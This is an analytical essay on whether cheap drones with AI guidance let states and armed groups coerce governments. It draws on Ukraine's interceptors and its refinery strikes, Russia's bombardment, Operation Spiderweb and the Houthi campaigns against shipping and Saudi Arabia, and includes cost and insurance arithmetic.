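For now, an FPV pilot generally still flies one drone at a time. Terminal guidance does little to change this because it takes over late in the flight. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about eleven minutes to reach a target 15 kilometres away. If the software flies the last 500 to 1,000 metres, it frees the pilot for 23 to 45 seconds, or 3 to 7 percent of the flight. For each operator to launch many more drones, the drones would have to navigate and find targets on their own. The Fourth Law expects AI to reduce pilots' workload over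 the next two or three years, but not to replace them.

### AI on the defending side

Defenders use the same kind of software. Ukraine uses interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram incoming drones or explode beside them, so that it doesn't have to fire an expensive missile at every Shahed. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, reports that interceptors account for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills and that their success rates with AI assistance are as high as 95 percent, which is probably a best case.

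Guiding an interceptor is harder than guiding a drone into a truck. The head of The Fourth Law told the Ukrainian press that software can spot a Shahed fairly easily, but that controlling an aircraft at high speed, in thin air and strong winds, is difficult. The company's anti-Shahed module, which costs about $300, draws a box around the target in the pilot's thermal camera view, and the pilot still flies the interceptor.

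Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December 2026 that his forces were stopping 95 to 100 percent of ordinary propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia has responded with the Geran-4, a jet-powered descendant of the Shahed that uses speed and altitude to get past the low-cost interceptors Ukraine depends on (Altman, 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*). In September, Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet drones Russia launched, and more than 1,200 got through. By early December, Drapatyi put the rate at 80 percent or more.

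The number of drones an attacker needs depends heavily on the interception rate. To get 100 drones through, Russia would have to launch about 220 if Ukraine stopped 55 percent, 500 if it stopped 80 percent, and 2,000 if it stopped 95 percent. An increase from 55 to 95 percent would multiply Russia's costs by nine, and terminal guidance would not offset that even if the optimistic claims for it were true.

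But Ukraine gets these results with a large and expensive air-defence system, which a poorer state could not copy quickly. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones, and Drapatyi complained of a shortage of missiles for the F-16s. Near the front, Ukraine counted 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week to 4 November and reported stopping almost 91 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 90% російських «Ланцетів» і «Молній»* (2026). At that rate, more than 700 got through. All these rates come from Ukraine, which has reasons to make its defences look good, but also to stress the gaps when it wants more missiles.

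### How long an advantage lasts

Neither side keeps a lead for long. CSIS found that an enemy can copy hardware designs within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer. Ukraine began using AI guidance on FPV drones at scale in 2025. By August 2026, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted in The Strategist, was reporting that Russia extensively used strike drones with onboard target recognition and terminal guidance. This suggests that Ukraine's lead lasted about a year.

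The parts for onboard AI are fairly easy to get. More than half of the AI-related components that Bondar traced in Russian drones came from US companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics, which Russia obtained despite sanctions.

Some advantages last only months. When Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, it turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Ukraine raised its interception rate for jet drones by about 25 percentage points in roughly three months. In December, Ukrinform's *ウクライナでＡＩ搭載迎撃用無人機が露軍ジェット式無人機を初めて正面迎撃* (2026) reported that an AI-equipped interceptor had destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on for the first time. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska thinks the lightest mid-range drones can no longer disrupt supply lines, less than a year after Ukraine's campaign against those lines began to grow quickly.

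A small group would struggle to keep its drones' AI up to date. It could buy a guidance module that works well today, but it would have no engineers to retrain the software after the state changed its camouflage or defences. It might also not know which module to buy. The Strategist notes that some of the AI targeting systems manufacturers rushed to the front did not prove effective, and the head of The Fourth Law wants standard benchmarks so that armies can tell which ones work.

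### The organisation behind a drone unit

An FPV team at the front may have only a few people, but it relies on a very large organisation. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine went from seven firms making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to more than 500 firms making 4.5 million in 2025. Britain helps fund the defence ministry's centre for military AI. Developers can train their software on Ukraine's battlefield footage, which totalled 228 years in 2024, according to Forces News. Delta, the army's battlefield-management system, combines reports and video into a shared picture. The head of the ministry's AI centre says Delta's AI detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware, in roughly 2.2 seconds. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on more equipment, so the army learns which drones work and directs money toward them.

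A small group could buy some of this, but not all of it:

| What the unit relies on | Could a small group buy it? |
|---|---|
| Drones | Yes, though probably not by the hundred thousand |
| Guidance software | Perhaps. The Fourth Law sells to governments and drone makers, so a group would need a middleman, a sponsor or a copy |
| Pilots | Yes, and guidance shortens their training |
| Software updates | Only for as long as a supplier is willing to provide them |
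| Training data | No, though a finished product already contains what its maker learned from the data |
| Intelligence on targets | For fixed and well-known sites, largely. For moving forces, not without a sponsor or a network of its own |
| Money to replace losses every month | Only with a steady income or a sponsor |

The dispute over the true hit rate makes little difference to how many people the invented group from earlier would need. To get 100 hits a month from operators who each launch 20 drones, it would need 210 people at the Nemesis brigade's 50 percent hit rate and about 206 at the manufacturers' 80 percent.

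The hit rate matters more for the budget. At $450 a drone, raising it from 20 percent to 50 percent cuts the monthly cost from $225,000 to $90,000. But if the state then learned to stop 90 percent of the drones on their way in, and half of the rest hit, the group would need 100 operators and 2,000 drones a month, at a cost of $900,000. That is more operators than it needed before it bought the software, and four times the monthly cost.

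Few states could build defences like Ukraine's quickly, and a group might win its concession before they did. But terminal guidance is most useful against jamming, and hand-flown drones can hit a state that has not yet put up jammers, as criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia have found. In the early months of a campaign, when a small group's chances are probably best, the software may therefore add fairly little to what a cheap drone and a competent pilot can already do.

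## Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian oil

Ukraine's campaign against Russia's oil industry is the largest test so far of whether cheap drones can make a great power concede. Because refineries don't move, the campaign tests cheap hardware more than AI guidance. Ukraine has asked Russia to stop bombing its energy network in exchange for a halt to the refinery strikes, which is a fairly small demand, and to end the war, which is a very large one. By early December 2026 Russia was running short of gasoline but had agreed to neither.

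### How the campaign grew

Ukraine carried out about 580 air and drone strikes inside Russia in 2023, 7,244 in 2024 and 6,176 in the first half of 2025, according to conflict data cited in CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. Figures for the number of drones launched are scarcer. Missile Matters' *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* gives estimates that Ukraine launched more than 7,000 long-range drones in March 2026, which would be more than Russia launched that month, but says these estimates are hard to confirm.

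Counts of successful hits differ widely. The law firm Steptoe reports 194 on Russian energy targets in the first half of 2026, eleven times as many as a year earlier. Re:Russia's *The Second Theatre of War*, which draws on Ukrainian news reports, found only 68 on oil infrastructure from January to May. Reaching Steptoe's total would take another 126 hits in June alone, so the two counts probably cover different things. Re:Russia includes only strikes on significant targets. By its count, the rate of hits on oil and other industrial sites barely changed, at about 17 a month in both 2025 and early 2026.

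The strikes reached further and hit harder. Of the 32 successful strikes that Re:Russia recorded in the first half of 2025, only two (6 percent) were more than 900 kilometres deep, compared with 45 percent in 2026. The Insider reported that in July 2026 Ukraine hit Russia's largest refinery, at Omsk, about 2,500 kilometres away. Engineers also increased the warhead of the Liutyi, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, from 50 kilograms to as much as 75.

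Ukraine also spent months destroying the defences in its drones' way. Missile Matters cites a count of 237 attacks on air-defence targets and 196 on radars and jamming equipment between June 2025 and March 2026. By June 2026, drones were hitting the Kapotnya refinery in Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that these strikes showed even the capital's heavy defences could not stop every drone.

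Press reports in 2025 priced the FP-1, another common long-range drone, at about $55,000 and the Liutyi at about $200,000. At the lower price, 7,000 drones cost $385 million. Re:Russia counted about 24 successful strikes a month that spring, or roughly 300 launches and $16 million per successful strike. These figures are probably too high, because many of the drones were decoys or headed for airfields and radars. But even at a third of that cost, few armed groups could pay for a strike every day or two.

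### From a damaged refinery to the state budget

Early in 2026 Ukraine mostly hit Russian export ports, where a strike usually destroys a few storage tanks and loading soon resumes. It then shifted to refineries, which distill crude oil and then turn much of the result into gasoline and diesel in more complex secondary units. Partsvania, in *How Ukraine’s Campaign Against Refineries Is Reshaping Russia’s War Economy*, explains that this worked better because repairing the secondary units takes compressors, catalysts and electronics that Russia used to buy from the West. Sanctions can therefore stretch a repair from weeks to months.

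The damage is seldom permanent, though. ZN.UA's *From burning refineries to a naval blockade* argues that shutting a refinery for several months takes missiles with warheads of several hundred kilograms. With drones, Ukraine has to strike the same refineries repeatedly. By the summer of 2026, it had hit the Ryazan and Saratov refineries 15 times each. A group that ran out of drones after one major strike would give the operator time to repair the plant.

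When refineries stop, oil companies export the crude they can't process, and fuel runs short at home. By the summer, shortages had reached 83 Russian regions, according to Partsvania. In Irkutsk, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, the governor limited drivers to 50 litres a day at state-run filling stations. The government banned exports of gasoline and jet fuel, and on 8 July it banned diesel exports too. CEPA's *Ukraine Strikes Russia’s Central Nervous System* reported that the government also began importing gasoline by sea from India.

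The effect on state revenue is less clear. The treasury loses fuel taxes and has to pay oil companies for selling fuel at home below export prices. These payments and a related tax refund came to about 1.03 trillion roubles from April to June, though Partsvania notes that they also depend on world prices and the exchange rate. The American and Israeli war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and made Russia's crude more valuable. Steptoe puts Russia's revenue from seaborne crude at €232 million a day in February and €348 million in June. The Spectator Australia argues that the strikes made sense with oil at $65 a barrel, but that at $110 they worsen a shortage that benefits the Russian budget. If so, the strikes hurt drivers and oil companies more than the people who decide whether to continue the war.

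### Why 2025 and late 2026 look so different

From August to November 2025, Ukraine made more than 60 successful strikes on refineries and knocked out over 26 percent of Russia's refining capacity, yet refining for the whole year fell by only 1.7 percent. Both percentages come from an analysis republished on benborges.xyz as *A Marathon, Not a Sprint*. NV's *Russian refineries see lowest oil flows since 2010* reports a similar fall of 1.6 percent in pipeline deliveries to refineries.

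The annual figure partly reflects eight months with fewer strikes, but losing 26 percent of refining for the other four would still have cut the year's total by almost 9 percent. Even in those four months, refineries received only 4.6 percent less crude than a year earlier. Russia could refine about 332 million tonnes a year but normally refined about 270 million, of which it used only 110–120 million at home. It could therefore restart idle units, send crude to other plants and cut exports before fuel ran short at home. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline*, Reuters also found that output fell by only 3–6 percent with a fifth of capacity offline.

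In 2026 the strikes used up most of this buffer. The think tank OSW and Voloshin's *Hitting diesel* (2026) both cite the data firm Kpler's estimates of how much crude Russia refined. The Straits Times' *Putin says Ukraine hits Russian oil plants despite Trump's requests, promises retaliation* (2026) reports an industry estimate that the November strikes had cut refining by 45 percent since late October.

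| Period | Crude refined, million barrels a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 5.0–5.2 | OSW |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | OSW |
| July 2026 | 3.6 | Steptoe |
| End of October 2026 | about 5 | Voloshin |
| Mid-November 2026 | about 2.75 | 45 percent below late October |

Russia's domestic consumption works out at roughly 2.3 million barrels a day, so by mid-November little was left to divert from exports. Average daily gasoline output was 24 percent lower in November than in October, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026), and the monthly total dropped from 3.4 million tonnes to 2.5 million. Demand was up to 3.1 million tonnes. Imports of about 500,000 tonnes, mostly gasoline, covered much of the gap, but not everywhere. According to drivers' reports collected by an app, the share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 percent on 10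 November to 49 percent on 29 November.

The two periods are not directly comparable. The 1.7 percent is a fall in all refining over a year, while the 24 percent is a fall in one fuel over a month, after a lull that had let refineries recover. The 2026 figures are also less certain, because Russia classified most of its remaining fuel statistics in late September. Still, the contrast suggests that harm to a state with large reserves can stay small for a long time and then rise quickly.

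### What Moscow conceded

On 28 June 2026 Vladimir Putin admitted for the first time that Russia had a "certain deficit" of fuel. PBS NewsHour's *Ukraine's drone set another Russian oil refinery ablaze* (2026) reports that he also disclosed and rejected a Ukrainian offer to halt deep strikes. He said Ukraine wanted to divide Russian society, stop the army's advance and start negotiations on its own terms, and added, "We will not give them that chance." Moscow had evidently understood Ukraine's demand. Admitting the shortage did Putin little harm, since drivers were already queuing for fuel and he needed to explain the coming imports.

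The closest thing to a concession was an energy ceasefire that Donald Trump announced on 11 October, writing that both sides had agreed to it. He had made a similar claim nearly a month earlier that turned out to be untrue, according to DeCamp's *Trump Again Claims That Russia and Ukraine Have Agreed* (2026). Volodymyr Zelensky called the new announcement "news to me" but told reporters that "if Moscow agrees, so do we" (The National, *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'*, 2026). Neither government confirmed a deal.

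Ukraine did seem to hold back. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Holds Off Refinery Attacks for Second Day After Trump Ceasefire Claim* (2026) found no refinery strikes in the overnight attack of 13 October. Ukraine said Russia kept hitting its energy sites throughout. The pause ended within days, although the two sides disagree about when. Russia's deputy prime minister accused Ukraine of attacking two refineries on 14 October, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Ukraine Attacks Two Oil Refineries, Shows No Move Toward Energy Ceasefire* (2026). Cook's *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (2026) dates the resumption to 15 October. The heaviest strikes resumed at the end of the month.

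In October, Washington put pressure mainly on Ukraine. The Iran war had raised American fuel prices, midterm elections were weeks away, and Trump wanted the refinery strikes to stop. Two days before his announcement, the US Treasury authorised purchases of Russian diesel, though no tanker carrying it reached the United States. Ukraine's strikes had added to a shortage that hurt the United States, its own backer, which responded by easing sanctions on Russia. Ukraine may also have come under pressure in April, when it stopped hitting Russia's main export ports for a time. Re:Russia considers American and European requests a plausible reason for the pause.

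Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators then met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, the first such talks in nine months, according to Rouhana (2026), in *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap*. Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026) reported that they agreed to exchange prisoners but made no breakthrough on territory. The fuel shortage may have made Moscow more willing to attend, but there are other explanations. The Iran war, which began shortly after the previous round, probably took up much of Washington's attention, and Trump was pushing for a deal. The two sides had also exchanged prisoners many times before.

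Russia's behaviour around the talks doesn't suggest it wanted relief. According to Kommersant (2026), Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 30 October that Moscow would not raise the refinery strikes in Abu Dhabi. He also said it opposed any pause in the fighting because a pause would give Ukrainians a respite. A government that wanted the strikes to stop might say the same to hide its weakness. But Russia also attacked Ukrainian energy sites 128 times in the week before the talks, by Ukraine's count, and on 24 November Putin promised to retaliate for the refinery strikes.

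In early December, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about peace. The day before, Trump envoy Jared Kushner had spoken of "very, very positive progress" on security guarantees for Ukraine, according to *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026). Russia had still not agreed to a ceasefire or given up any of the territory it claims.

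### Could the strikes still end the war?

Bidochko argues in *Will Ukraine's 'long-range sanctions' decide the war?* that Ukraine's strikes are changing the course of the war. On this view, Russia's size has become a weakness, because it can't defend refineries, pumping stations and railways across eleven time zones at once. Fuel shortages also affect the army, especially in Crimea, which Russia supplies over a few exposed routes. CSIS predicted in mid-2026 that the two countries' long-range strikes were more likely than the ground fighting to force a settlement within six months.

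Fuel shortages in the army probably matter more than queues at filling stations. A shortage that stalled the army would lower Moscow's estimate of its chances of winning, and Pape found that denial of this kind works better than punishment. Putin insists the strikes have no effect at the front, but Western analysts cited by PBS NewsHour say the strikes have slowed the Russian army.

Others think the strikes do serious but not decisive damage. *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?* (Vakulenko, 2025) called the harm to fuel production serious but probably not critical, and *Russia's oil sector bruised but not broken by Ukraine's drone strikes* (Aris, 2026) reached a similar view the following June. Missile Matters compares the campaign to the Allied bombing of Germany, where arms production kept rising until mid-1944 but would have risen further without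 the bombing. By that standard, the strikes can be well worth their cost to Ukraine even if they never force a concession.

Chatham House's *Ukraine's best defence against Putin's energy war* (November 2025) argued that a faster pace of strikes would push the Kremlin to accept at least an energy ceasefire. Ukraine did far more damage over the next year, and Russia still refused a ceasefire. That counts against the prediction, though not conclusively, since refining had been close to domestic consumption for only a few weeks. A better test is whether Russia still refuses if refining stays that low through the winter.

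Even the smaller deal would require Russia to stop attacking Ukraine's power grid in return for protecting its own refineries. Russia considers those attacks one of its best means of coercion, which helps explain its refusal. A 30-day moratorium on energy strikes in March 2025 broke down quickly, and Chatham House thinks this was partly because Russia had the advantage at the time.

### Russia's bombardment of Ukraine

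Russia has tried the same strategy with more firepower. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* describes Russia's missile and drone campaign as a classic punishment strategy, meant to make Ukraine and its supporters accept Moscow's terms, which include Ukraine withdrawing from four regions and giving up on joining NATO. Russia launched about 250 Shaheds in October 2022 and about 5,500 in October 2025. Reports of damage rose from 358 in 2023 to 1,553 in 2025. On one night in December 2025, missiles and nearly 500 drones left over a million people without power.

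Ukraine has not accepted those terms. CSIS concludes that the bombardment has neither broken the country's political cohesion nor fully degraded its power grid. Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the current front line, but Hyatt notes that this has long been Kyiv's position, so it is not a new concession.

CSIS worries most about Russia's ballistic missiles, which are expensive and carry much larger warheads than Shahed-type drones. Ukraine often stops more than 85 percent of the drones, but in 2026 it was intercepting only about 10 percent of the missiles. CSIS thinks the missiles put growing pressure on Zelensky to find a way out of the war. Even a state that can launch thousands of drones a month may exert the most coercive pressure with weapons that no small group could build.

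Both governments have strong reasons to hold out. Each thinks it would lose territory or security by giving in, and each can hope that the other will tire first.

### Operation Spiderweb

The strongest evidence that a small team can do strategic damage is a different Ukrainian operation, the attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Ukraine used 117 small quadcopters, which it had smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins carried on trucks. The trucks parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 destroyed. Even that was a serious loss, because several were long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds.

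Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks. According to the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which ran the operation, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. The SBU did not publish how many would have missed without the software. The aircraft were parked in the open and the drones started close by, so surprise and access probably mattered more than the AI.

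The SBU, a state intelligence service with tens of thousands of employees, spent about eighteen months on the operation, though its team on the ground may have been small. It had to study the bases, set up a site inside Russia, get the drones and explosives across the border, train pilots and bring its agents home before the attack. Even so, one of the five planned attacks failed when a truck caught fire before its drones could launch.

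Terrorist groups have also planned for years in secret, so a non-state group might manage a smaller version of the attack against a less watchful state. Repeating the attack would be harder because Russia, once it knew about the method, could search trucks and move or shelter its aircraft. Compellence usually requires a threat that the attacker can keep carrying out. At peace talks in Istanbul the day after the attack, Russia still demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all four regions.

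### The size of the attacker

Cheap drones have almost certainly lowered the cost of doing a given amount of harm at long range. A Storm Shadow, the British-French cruise missile that Ukraine also uses, costs more than $2 million and carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms. An FP-1 drone costs $55,000 and carries about 60 kilograms, so each kilogram of warhead costs about a fifth as much. The saving disappears if a drone is less than a fifth as likely to get through, and a heavy warhead can break things that several light ones can't. But Ukraine can build enough drones to attack refineries every few days, and it could never get enough cruise missiles to do that.

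That lower cost helped Ukraine, a state of more than 30 million people with its own arms industry and air force. Western governments supply it with money and weapons, and Chatham House reports that they also help with targeting. Even so, Ukraine took until November 2026 to cut Russian refining close to Russia's domestic consumption, and it still had no concession on the war. A group that spent $10 million a year on FP-1s could buy about 180, fewer than Ukraine launched on an average day in March 2026. That might be enough to frighten a country with one refinery and poor air defences, but Russia has 38 major refineries.

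## The Houthis against shipping, the United States and Saudi Arabia

The Houthis are a Yemeni armed movement that seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and now governs most of the country's population. They are much weaker than Ukraine, but they have probably used drones and missiles to win more from governments than any other armed group has. Their territory lies beside the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 32 kilometres wide at the southern end of the Red Sea. About 12 percent of world trade usually passes through it, according to AsiaOne's *Yemen's Iranian-backed Houthis say they will block Saudi shipping* (2026). Since late 2023 the Houthis have used this position, along with Iranian weapons and training, against Israel, the United States, Saudi Arabia and shipping companies.

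### The Gaza campaign, November 2023 to January 2025

On 19 November 2023 Houthi fighters landed a helicopter on the Galaxy Leader, a car carrier with a part-Israeli owner, and took the ship and its 25 crew to Yemen. They demanded that Israel end its war in Gaza and let in food and medicine. At first they threatened only Israeli ships. In December they extended the threat to any ship bound for an Israeli port, and in January 2024, after American and British aircraft began bombing Yemen, to American and British ships.

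The Houthis attacked more than 100 vessels, sank two (the Rubymar and the Tutor) and killed at least four sailors. American and European warships shot down many of the drones and missiles, and Israel bombed the Houthis' main port, Hodeidah, but the attacks continued. Israel fought on in Gaza until it agreed a ceasefire with Hamas in January 2025, and the Houthis then halted most attacks and freed the Galaxy Leader's crew. Stopping when the ceasefire began made their later promises of restraint more believable.

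### The American bombing and the truce of May 2025

Israel cut off aid to Gaza in early March 2025, and the Houthis announced that they would attack Israeli ships again. On 15 March, before they had hit any, Donald Trump ordered a much heavier bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider, to restore free passage through the Red Sea.

Over seven weeks American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including the fuel port of Ras Isa. They hit the port to cut off the Houthis' main source of fuel and deprive them of revenue, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities* (2026). The Houthis said that strike killed more than 70 people. By press estimates, the campaign cost the United States over $1 billion. The Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, and the navy lost two fighter jets in accidents aboard a carrier.

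On 6 May Trump announced the bombing would stop. Oman, which had mediated, said neither side would attack the other, and that this covered American ships in the Red Sea and the strait. The terms did not mention Israel.

Trump said the Houthis had capitulated, and there is some truth in this. The bombing had done them real damage. They had been firing at American warships since March, but they stopped and left American ships alone in the months that followed.

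The Houthis said Washington had backed down. The United States had set out to make the Red Sea safe for everyone but accepted a truce that protected only its own ships. Merchant ships gained nothing immediately, because the Houthis had not attacked one since December 2024. The truce also left the Houthis free to attack Israel, and two days before it, one of their missiles had landed beside Tel Aviv's main airport. American officials told reporters that the campaign was using up precision weapons quickly and that Trump had wanted results within about a month.

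The truce looks most like a trade in which each side gave up something that mattered little to it. The Houthis had started attacking American ships largely in response to American bombing. The United States had little at stake in the Red Sea. In a group chat that leaked in March, Vice President JD Vance pointed out that only 3 percent of American trade goes through the Suez Canal, compared with 40 percent of Europe's. Ending a seven-week-old air campaign was a modest concession, and Trump could present it as a victory, which limited the damage to reputation. The Houthis did coerce the United States, but their demand was about as easy to meet as the demand to withdraw from Beirut in 1984.

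### Two sinkings, then a pause

On 6 July 2025 men in small boats attacked the Magic Seas, a Greek-operated cargo ship, with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. Remote-controlled boats packed with explosives followed. The crew escaped, and the Houthis boarded the ship and sank it with demolition charges. The next day they began a similar attack on the Eternity C, which sank on 9 July. At least four of the 25 people aboard were dead or presumed dead, and the Houthis took others captive.

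This time the Houthis demanded that shipping companies stop serving Israeli ports, where ships from both operators' fleets had called. The United States did not resume bombing. Israel struck Ras Isa and two other ports that month, and in August it killed the Houthis' prime minister and several other ministers. The Houthis hit another cargo ship in September, then stopped after Israel and Hamas agreed to a new ceasefire in October. Most container lines waited another nine months before coming back.

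### The war with Saudi Arabia in 2026

Saudi Arabia imposed an air and sea blockade on Houthi-held Yemen in 2015. It eased the blockade under a truce in 2022 but never fully lifted it, according to DeCamp's *Yemeni Forces Announce Maritime Blockade on Saudi Arabia* (2026). In July 2026 the Saudis bombed Sanaa's airport to stop a plane from landing with a Houthi delegation returning from Iran. The Houthis fired at a Saudi airport in response, and on 20 July they banned Saudi shipping from the strait, presenting the ban as retaliation for the Saudi blockade.

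Saudi Arabia was unusually vulnerable at the time. Iran had choked off the Strait of Hormuz, on the other side of the Arabian Peninsula, after the United States and Israel attacked it in February. Saudi Arabia was therefore sending about 4 million barrels of oil a day, 4 percent of world supply, by pipeline to the Red Sea, according to *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026). Iran had its own motive for closing the Red Sea route. Days before the ban, *After Hormuz, Iran Turns to Red Sea Gateway as New Pressure Point* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that Tehran was signalling it could use the Houthis to do so.

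The Houthis hit at least one tanker that week, and in August a suspected Houthi attack killed three crew on a small cargo ship. On 3 September they launched a ground offensive. By 11 September they had taken Yemen's whole western coast and landed by boat on Perim, the island in the middle of the strait, according to Xinhua's *Houthis seize Yemen's entire western coast after taking Bab al-Mandab Strait area* (2026). They later lost the positions around the strait, then regained them in November when government troops withdrew to defend the southern city of Aden. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026) explains that holding Perim lets the Houthis board ships from armed speedboats as well as fire at them from a distance.

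On 20 November the Houthis threatened to attack Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports if the Saudi-led coalition struck Hodeidah. The threat failed to deter the coalition, which struck anyway. On 25 November the Houthis said they had hit the ports of Jeddah and Jazan, and promised to continue until the airstrikes stopped and the blockade ended. The coalition confirmed minor damage at Jazan and said it had shot down eight drones, one of them near Jeddah's port, according to Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim attacks on Saudi ports of Jeddah, Jazan* (2026). Four days later the Houthis claimed a second attack on Jeddah, which Riyadh did not confirm. Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition reports Houthi attack on Farasan port, intercepts missile, drones* (2026) reported that a ballistic missile damaged a pier at Farasan, another Saudi port, on 5 December without injuring anyone.

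Saudi Arabia has responded mainly by bombing. The Houthis said airstrikes on telecommunications buildings in Hodeidah killed 17 people in late November. There are also signs of bargaining. In September, a Lebanese newspaper affiliated with Hezbollah, a Houthi ally, claimed that Riyadh was seeking a two-week ceasefire and talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia reportedly seeking two-week ceasefire, talks with Houthis*. In late November, the Houthis disclosed a seven-point offer that they said they had sent to Riyadh through Oman. It would reopen ports and airports, end blockades and attacks on civilian infrastructure, and let oil exports resume, with the revenue paying public salaries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. The Houthis said Riyadh had not replied.

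### How a few hits move trade

Ordinary ship insurance excludes war. A committee in the London insurance market lists dangerous waters, and before a ship enters them, its owner must tell the insurer and usually pay a war-risk premium. The premium is a percentage of the ship's value and buys about seven days' cover. Insurers can change their quotes daily, so a threat can raise the cost of a voyage before any attack.

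In the week of the Saudi ban, insurance premiums for the southern Red Sea rose from about 0.3 percent of a ship's value before the announcement to 0.75 percent the day after. They passed 1 percent once security sources had confirmed a hit on the tanker Encelia, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Insurance Costs for Red Sea Voyages Surge After Houthi Attacks* (2026). For a $100 million ship, the announcement added $450,000 to the premium and the hit added at least another $250,000. Tan and Verma (2026) reported in *Three Tankers Carrying Saudi Crude Make U-Turns in Red Sea* that three tankers taking Saudi crude to China and India had already turned back towards Suez the day after the ban.

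The first campaign affected traffic the most. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) gives weekly figures for container ships in TEU, a unit equal to one twenty-foot container. The table combines these figures with premiums quoted in the shipping press.

| Period | War-risk premium | Container capacity through Suez, TEU a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before the attacks | Under 0.1% | About 1,290,000 |
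| Early 2024 | 0.7–1% | About 141,000, the average from February 2024 to mid-2026 |
| July 2025, after the sinkings | 0.7%, some quotes of 1% | Still at that low level |
| September–October 2026, no Saudi link | 0.2–0.3% | 753,000, for all container ships |
| September 2026, Saudi-linked tankers | About 3% at Yanbu, up to 7% further south | Not applicable |

Container capacity fell by 89 percent, although the risk to any one ship was small. About 13,000 ships of all kinds still used the canal in 2024, roughly half as many as the year before, and the Houthis attacked fewer than one in a hundred. Owners couldn't tell which ship would be attacked next, partly because the Houthis kept expanding their list of targets.

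In 2026 the Houthis named a narrower target, and shipping companies largely believed them. Within days of the fall of Perim, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, two of the largest container lines, moved four more services back to the Suez Canal (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Accelerate Return to Suez Despite Red Sea Risks*). By mid-October, services using the Red Sea had 63 percent of the container capacity between the Far East and Europe (Ship & Bunker, *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*). But across all routes that could use either the canal or the Cape of Good Hope, the canal's share was only 36 percent, down from 80 percent before the attacks.

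In September insurers were charging Saudi-linked tankers at least ten times as much as other ships in the same sea. The Houthis' promise to spare everyone else made the threat to Saudi Arabia more precise and gave other governments less reason to intervene. The Maritime Executive doubts that the promise will last, because the Houthis are badly short of money and often cite Egypt's Suez Canal fees as a precedent for charging ships fees of their own.

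### One voyage, by Suez or round Africa

Consider a $100 million container ship sailing from Asia to Europe in October 2026. Going round Africa takes about two weeks longer than using the Suez Canal, according to Ship & Bunker. Suppose the ship burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day at $850 a tonne, costs $50,000 a day to hire, and would pay $600,000 to use the canal. The extra time and the fuel price are based on reported figures, and the fuel price is close to that month's market price. The other figures are assumptions.

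| Going round Africa | Cost |
|---|---|
| Extra fuel: 14 days × 100 tonnes × $850 | $1,190,000 |
| Extra hire: 14 days × $50,000 | $700,000 |
| Canal toll saved | −$600,000 |
| **Net extra cost** | **$1,290,000** |

Using Suez costs the owner the same as avoiding it when the war-risk premium is about 1.3 percent. Suez is about $1 million cheaper at a premium of 0.25 percent and $1.7 million more expensive at 3 percent. A Saudi tanker bound for Asia has a worse choice, because it can avoid the strait only by sailing north, through the Mediterranean and around Africa.

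Fuel was roughly a third cheaper in 2024, which would put the break-even premium a little under 1 percent. Insurance can therefore explain most of the diversions at the peak, but not those in quieter months, when premiums were around 0.3 percent. Companies also worried about their crews and didn't want to rebuild their schedules only to change them again after the next attack.

The diversions also brought the container lines some benefit. They raised worldwide demand for container ships by about 10 percent, according to an estimate by the shipping association BIMCO reported by MarineLink, and this helped push up freight rates. Customers bore much of the cost, as did Egypt, whose income from the canal fell by about $6 billion in 2024 although the Houthis had made no demands of Egypt.

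### A $2 million missile for a $20,000 drone

American destroyers often shot down Houthi drones with the SM-2, a missile that costs about $2.1 million. Common estimates for a long-range Shahed-type drone start at about $20,000. At that price, the missile costs about 105 times as much as the drone.

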